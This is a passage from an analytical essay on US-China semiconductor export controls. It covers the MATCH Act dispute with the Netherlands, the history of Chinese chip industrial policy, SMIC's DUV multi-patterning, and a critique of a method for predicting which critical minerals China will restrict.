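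The case for the bill follows from the etching machine example. American companies already face these restrictions, so when an ally still sells a machine to China, they lose business and China isn't held back. China also depends on imports for lithography. By VerWey's figures, ASML had roughly 90 percent of the market by 2024 and Canon and Nikon had most of the rest, so a lasting ban would need Japan as well as the Netherlands. The servicing rule could work faster than a sales ban because it would affect machines that Chinese factories already own.

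Supporters also doubt that talks alone will be enough. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, asked the secretary of state in April to press the Dutch. According to the Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Urges U.S. Engagement with the Netherlands to Close Export Control Loopholes* (2026), he cited reports that ASML planned to start shipping certain advanced lithography systems to China by the end of the year.

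The Dutch object first to the method. In June their foreign trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, went to Washington to see Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and members of Congress, Sterling and Alper reported in *Dutch official presses US lawmakers over China chip export bill*. The Dutch position was that the Netherlands must decide on its own export controls. In November Sjoerdsma told the Dutch parliament that the country "will not be dictated to" and that the US bill could stop ASML from doing any business in China, according to Quell (2026) in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*.

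Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), the Chinese state agency Xinhua's summary of a POLITICO report. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that allies must agree on controls and not impose them on one another. Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026) reported that he also insisted Europe's existing controls were effective and had "no leakage".

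That last point doesn't really answer the bill's supporters, who complain mainly about machines that ASML may legally sell. Even if nobody evades a control, it can still cover too few machines.

The economic objections are stronger. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimated that up to $9 billion in sales was at risk. VerWey's history suggests that losing those sales would matter beyond the Netherlands, because ASML needed its customers' money to finish EUV and American chip designers depend on whatever it builds next. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, has argued that a ban would only make Chinese rivals develop their own machines faster. The etching machines of 2016 show that this can happen. But ASML is still the only commercial supplier of EUV machines seven years after the Dutch cut China off, so a control can last a long time if the technology is hard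 enough to develop.

In *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe*, Reiners (2026) also points to the risk of Chinese retaliation. China imposed controls on rare earths in 2025 in response to American trade measures, but they hit European companies too. Reiners expects that coercing Europe would also strengthen European politicians who are hostile to the United States or friendly to China.

The United States could probably make ASML comply for now, because ASML's machines rely on American parts, including Cymer's light sources for both DUV and EUV. Its ability to keep doing so is less certain. If companies choose suppliers for profit and reliability, as VerWey found, a European company that loses a large market because of its American parts has a reason to replace them. Foreign satellite makers did something similar when they built products for customers that American firms couldn't serve. Replacing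 Cymer would be far harder and might take many years. A control agreed with the Netherlands and Japan avoids this problem but may come later and cover less.

Reiners wrote in mid-November that the bill had looked unlikely to pass until a chip-smuggling scandal weakened Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive, who had been an influential opponent of strict controls. Congress now seems likely to add it to the annual defence bill. In early December the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, announced a direct appeal to Congress, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026). Reiners expects that even if the bill passes, the White House will be able to leave its toughest provisions unused. ASML would then have to plan around whatever this president or the next one decides.

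## How does he expect China to respond, and what has it done?

VerWey expected American restrictions to strengthen China's determination to make its own chips, but he was much less sure that it would succeed. He gave his reasons in a two-part 2019 study for the trade commission's journal. The July part of *Chinese Semiconductor Industrial Policy* (VerWey, 2019) is a history of Chinese planning since 1956. In the August part, he asked why the plans had failed and whether the latest one would do better.

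### Sixty years of plans

By 1965 China's chip industry was well ahead of Taiwan's and South Korea's. But state laboratories did the research while state factories elsewhere did the manufacturing, so new technology seldom reached the factories. The Cultural Revolution then undid most of the progress. By 1985 state factories had imported 24 second-hand production lines, and only one factory met its targets.

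In the 1990s the Chinese government tried joint ventures with foreign companies. Project 908, with the American firm Lucent, took eight years to get from idea to production, and by then its chips were out of date. Project 909 paired the Chinese company Huahong with Japan's NEC and started on time, largely because NEC copied one of its existing plants and staffed it mainly with Japanese engineers. That left the Chinese side with little to learn from. When the memory market slumped, the venture lost 700 million yuan in one year.

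VerWey put most of the blame on badly spent money and a shortage of skilled people. National and local funds overlapped, and much of the money went to state companies that faced little competition. Foreign firms received more than half of one set of tax breaks. Many of the best engineers had gone abroad, and companies without skilled staff learn little from joint ventures. Taiwan, by contrast, drew home 19,000 US-trained technicians between 1980 and 1988. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan had also each concentrated on a small part of the market, such as memory chips or contract manufacturing.

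He thought export controls had slowed China only marginally. In the 1990s Chinese firms mostly wanted equipment too old for the controls to cover, and they could buy much of the rest in Europe or Japan. The controls did influence some decisions. Huahong chose NEC over IBM and Rockwell because it feared that the American companies wouldn't get export licences.

### What the state funds changed

In 2014 the government set up a national investment fund for chips, and provinces and cities created their own. The goal was $150 billion. By 2017, according to an industry estimate that VerWey cited, the national fund had secured about $21 billion and the local ones more than $80 billion. He wrote that the full $150 billion could build over 20 leading-edge factories. That seems too high, because at the $16 billion he gave for TSMC's newest plant, it would build nine.

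The funds were first used to buy foreign companies. Before 2014, Chinese companies had made six acquisitions of American chip firms, worth $213.8 million in total. By 2016 they had announced deals for 34, and the completed ones were worth $8.1 billion. Then the United States and Germany began to block such deals, and VerWey expected a 2018 American law to rule out large ones for the foreseeable future. That left domestic factories as the main use for the money.

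VerWey called the new plans China's best chance yet, but his forecasts are not entirely consistent. In the August abstract, he predicted that the plans would not produce advanced chips in volumes that could compete with the leading foreign companies, because China lacks skilled people and faces strong foreign competition. In the conclusion, he wrote that China has the planning, motivation and money to ensure its industry "eventually catches up with the worldwide leaders". Both forecasts could be right if catching up takes long enough, but he gave no date for it, so only the first can be tested.

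He was most optimistic about China's prospects in memory chips, which have lower technical barriers and short production cycles that reveal mistakes quickly. No Chinese-owned company was making them commercially at the time. Of the three projects he followed, Yangtze Memory and ChangXin have since become commercial producers. The third, Fujian Jinhua, was already on hold when he wrote, after BIS barred American firms from supplying it in October 2018. Jinhua is only one case, a new company with a half-equipped factory, but it shows how much a control can damage a chipmaker that has not finished equipping its factory.

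He was more pessimistic about processors, estimating that SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, was five to six years behind TSMC and had about a tenth of its volume.

### Advanced chips without EUV

CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel* describes Huawei's August 2023 launch of the Mate 60 Pro, a phone that marked the company's return to 5G after years of tightening American controls. SMIC made the phone's processor on a 7-nanometre process. TSMC had reached volume production at 7 nanometres in 2018, so SMIC was about five years behind, the same gap as before, even though the EUV machine it had ordered never arrived.

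SMIC did it with DUV machines. The narrowest line that a lithography machine can print in a dense pattern with one exposure is roughly a quarter of the light's wavelength divided by the numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the lens can use. Immersion DUV machines use light of 193 nanometres and have an aperture of 1.35, which gives a limit of about 36 nanometres. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. With an aperture of 0.33, the limit is about 10. (The "7 nanometres" in the name of a process is a label and not the width of any line.)

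Chipmakers get below the DUV limit with repeated exposures, which ChinaTalk's *Litho World & Commerce* calls multi-patterning. The images must line up almost perfectly, and every extra exposure takes machine time and can introduce defects.

This is worse for AI chips than for phone chips because AI chips are much larger. As a made-up example, suppose each lithography step leaves 0.01 fatal defects per square centimetre, scattered at random. The share of chips with no fatal defects is then e^(−AD), where A is the chip's area and D is the total number of fatal defects per square centimetre. D is 0.34 with the 34 DUV steps that VerWey cited for a 7-nanometre chip, and 0.09 with nine EUV steps. For a phone chip of one square centimetre, 71 percent would work with DUV and 91 percent with EUV. For an AI chip of six square centimetres, the figures would be 13 and 58 percent.

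Actual yields for large chips can be better than this, because designers can disable a faulty part of a chip and still sell it. But the DUV factory also needs almost four times as many lithography passes for each wafer, and DUV machines are faster than EUV machines but not four times faster. A good phone chip is therefore weak evidence that China can make AI chips in large numbers.

The estimates of Huawei's output fit this, because they imply that it can make a fair number of chips but that those chips add up to little compute. If Nvidia's B300 is five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best chip, as Feith's comparison suggests, the 62,000 to 160,000 B300 equivalents he cited for 2026 would be roughly 310,000 to 1.3 million Huawei chips.

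VerWey's prediction of failure has so far held for AI chips, but he was judging success commercially. He worried that China might end up with products that sold only at home, as Japan's mobile phone makers once did. That would disappoint an investor, but a government that mainly wants compute Washington can't cut off could accept it, and could accept low yields too if it was willing to pay for them.

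### A Chinese EUV machine

To stop relying on multi-patterning, China would need to build its own EUV machine. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, discussed reports of a Chinese prototype in the CSIS podcast episode *China's EUV Manhattan Project and Export Control Mythbusting with Chris McGuire*.

EUV chips reached customers 13 years after ASML's first prototypes. China might move from prototype to production faster, because it knows that the technology works and which designs succeeded. VerWey's 2019 paper lists other advantages of latecomers: they can skip much of the basic research, hire people others have trained and buy from existing suppliers. Export controls remove much of that last advantage. ASML could buy its mirrors and lasers from German specialists, while a Chinese builder may have to develop its own.

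VerWey does not seem to have commented publicly on the prototype or on Huawei's AI chips.

### Have the controls slowed China or spurred it on?

The main evidence that the controls slowed China is Huawei's small output and Chinese executives' complaints of a chip shortage. This also fits VerWey's 2019 view that controls would be "particularly damaging" if other countries joined them, because China couldn't make key equipment itself. The Netherlands and Japan joined in 2023.

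On the opposite side, RealClearWorld's *The Limits of U.S. Export Controls on China* (2025) argues, like Steinfeld, that the controls speed up China's self-reliance. It cites an Australian Strategic Policy Institute finding that China leads in 57 of 64 critical technologies. This is weak evidence about chip controls, because most of the 64 have nothing to do with chips. If anything, it supports Feith's view that China pushes ahead with or without American restrictions.

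VerWey had more direct evidence from 2018, when the United States banned its companies from dealing with the Chinese telecoms firm ZTE. The ban, imposed in April, all but shut ZTE down until Washington lifted it in July. Some in China called the ban a "Sputnik moment", and the internet company Alibaba reportedly stepped up its investment in chips.

But his own account shows that the state's ambition is much older than the controls. The national fund dates from 2014, and China had issued more than 100 plans that mentioned chips in the decade before he wrote. The controls may have had more effect on customers. VerWey observed that Chinese state firms had made chips few people wanted, whereas Japan's chipmakers had grown by supplying other divisions of their own companies, which tested the products and quickly reported faults. A Chinese AI company that can't rely on getting Nvidia's chips has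 a reason to test Huawei's and report their faults. Beijing has strengthened that reason by refusing to admit most of the H200s.

So the controls have probably reduced China's current compute but improved its chipmakers' long-term prospects. Which effect matters more depends on how long the shortage lasts and how important those years turn out to be for AI. VerWey ended the 2019 study by calling for research on these short-term and long-term trade-offs.

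### Which materials could Beijing withhold?

China has also responded with its own export controls. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the two countries as working from opposite ends of the supply chain, with the United States strongest in advanced technology and China dominant in critical minerals. Nath and Bean write in *China's Critical Mineral Export Controls* that modern manufacturing has no substitutes for some processed metals, and that new sources can take years or even decades to develop.

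VerWey and six colleagues at his laboratory wrote NBR's *Critical Technology Supply Chains in the Asia-Pacific* (2023), which used 2021 trade data to look for chokepoints in American imports. It concluded that raw materials were the hardest to replace but also a good place to start, since one new source of a material can help several industries. VerWey and his colleagues wrote that the United States couldn't bring whole supply chains home. They suggested expanding production in South Korea, Taiwan and Japan, and investing in Southeast Asia.

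In 2025 Rafaelof and colleagues, VerWey among them, tried to predict which minerals China would restrict next. They gave each mineral a score:

- up to 5 points for China's share of extraction or production
- minus up to 5 points if Chinese producers depend on exports, because a ban would hurt them
- up to 11 points for importance to the United States, judged by government stockpile lists and public investment
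- up to 5 points if American supply is concentrated and China has a large share of it

Graphite, for example, got 5 − 1 + 8 + 5 = 17, which tied it for first with manganese and the rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets. The authors said the method wasn't statistically rigorous, and they didn't explain why importance to the United States should count for more than twice as much as anything else. Public investment in a mineral also raises its score in that category, because the investment marks the mineral as a target, even though it should eventually make the country less vulnerable.

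The score for gallium, which goes into specialised chips, is a more serious problem. Gallium was one of the first minerals that China restricted, yet it scored only 9, near the bottom of the 16 minerals on the list. One reason seems to be a mistake in the table, which gives gallium 3 points for dominance. China produces about 98 percent of the world's gallium, which should earn 5 points under the paper's own rule.

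The other reason is that only about 6 percent of American gallium arsenide wafer imports came directly from China in 2022. Most came from German and Japanese companies, which make the wafers from Chinese gallium. The paper explained this dependence well, but its score counts direct imports and so largely misses it. VerWey's 2022 testimony had a similar gap regarding Taiwan.

### How the predictions turned out

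| Material | Score | China's restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium | 9 | July 2023 |
| Germanium | 14 | July 2023 |
| Graphite | 17 | October 2023 |
| Antimony | 12 | August 2024 |
| Tungsten | 14 | February 2025 |
| Bismuth, indium, molybdenum, tellurium | not on the list | February 2025 |
| Rare earths | 17 | 2025 |

The authors had drafted their method before China restricted antimony, and they counted that as a success. What happened after they published is a better test. In February 2025 China began to require licences for products of five more minerals, according to Exiger's *China's New Critical Mineral Restrictions Will Cause Disruption Across Defense, Renewable Energy* (2025), a press release from a supply chain data company. Of those five, only tungsten was on their list. The rare earth controls later that year were a clearer success, although China had already restricted rare earth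 technology in 2023. The method seems better at ranking the minerals its authors thought to include than at identifying others.

They were more perceptive about how China would use its controls. China's exports of gallium and germanium to Germany, Japan and other countries resumed once its licensing system was running, but the data available by September 2024 showed none to the United States or the Netherlands that year. The authors took this as retaliation for the controls on chipmaking equipment. In December 2024, one day after BIS announced new chip restrictions, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

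They also noticed that regulations from September 2024 let China control goods made abroad with Chinese materials or technology, much like the American foreign direct product rule. China first used that power in October 2025, for rare earths, according to a Wall Street Journal article excerpted on the blog Law in Action. In the article, Dmitri Alperovitch, co-founder of the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, called the move "an intent to destroy the American AI industry". China has since shelved its extraterritorial rule, according to Sinica Podcast's *The China Chokepoints Nobody's Watching*, but could bring it back.

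The podcast's guests also see the licences as a way for Beijing to gather information. That fits Rafaelof and colleagues' finding that the application forms require exporters to hand over contracts and name the final user and purpose. Beijing can use these details to learn which foreign factories depend on which Chinese materials, including indirect dependence that import statistics miss.

China has used mineral controls for more than responding to chip controls. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Chained to China* (2025) found that China had used them to seek concessions in trade talks and to punish other countries. This makes its next move harder to predict, because the target may have no connection with the latest American rule.

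Rafaelof and colleagues recommended that governments and companies keep watching trade and investment data so they have time to look for other suppliers before a restriction arrives. A smelter in Tennessee, for instance, planned a $150 million plant that could recover about 40 tons of gallium and 30 tons of germanium a year. But Chinese producers could cut prices once it opened. Swings in the gallium price, which Rafaelof and colleagues blamed on China, had largely driven producers in Germany, Kazakhstan and Hungary out of business between 2013 and 2016. New producers may therefore need a guaranteed price.

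China's controls pose the same risk to Chinese companies as American controls do to American toolmakers. The authors expected China's ban on exporting magnet technology to hold back Chinese magnet companies that wanted to build plants abroad, and to leave room for foreign rivals. Something similar may be happening with indium phosphide, a material used in lasers for fast optical links. DIGITIMES (2026) reported in June that China had eased its controls on some indium phosphide wafers, but that Google and other cloud companies were still looking for additional suppliers, even at a higher cost.
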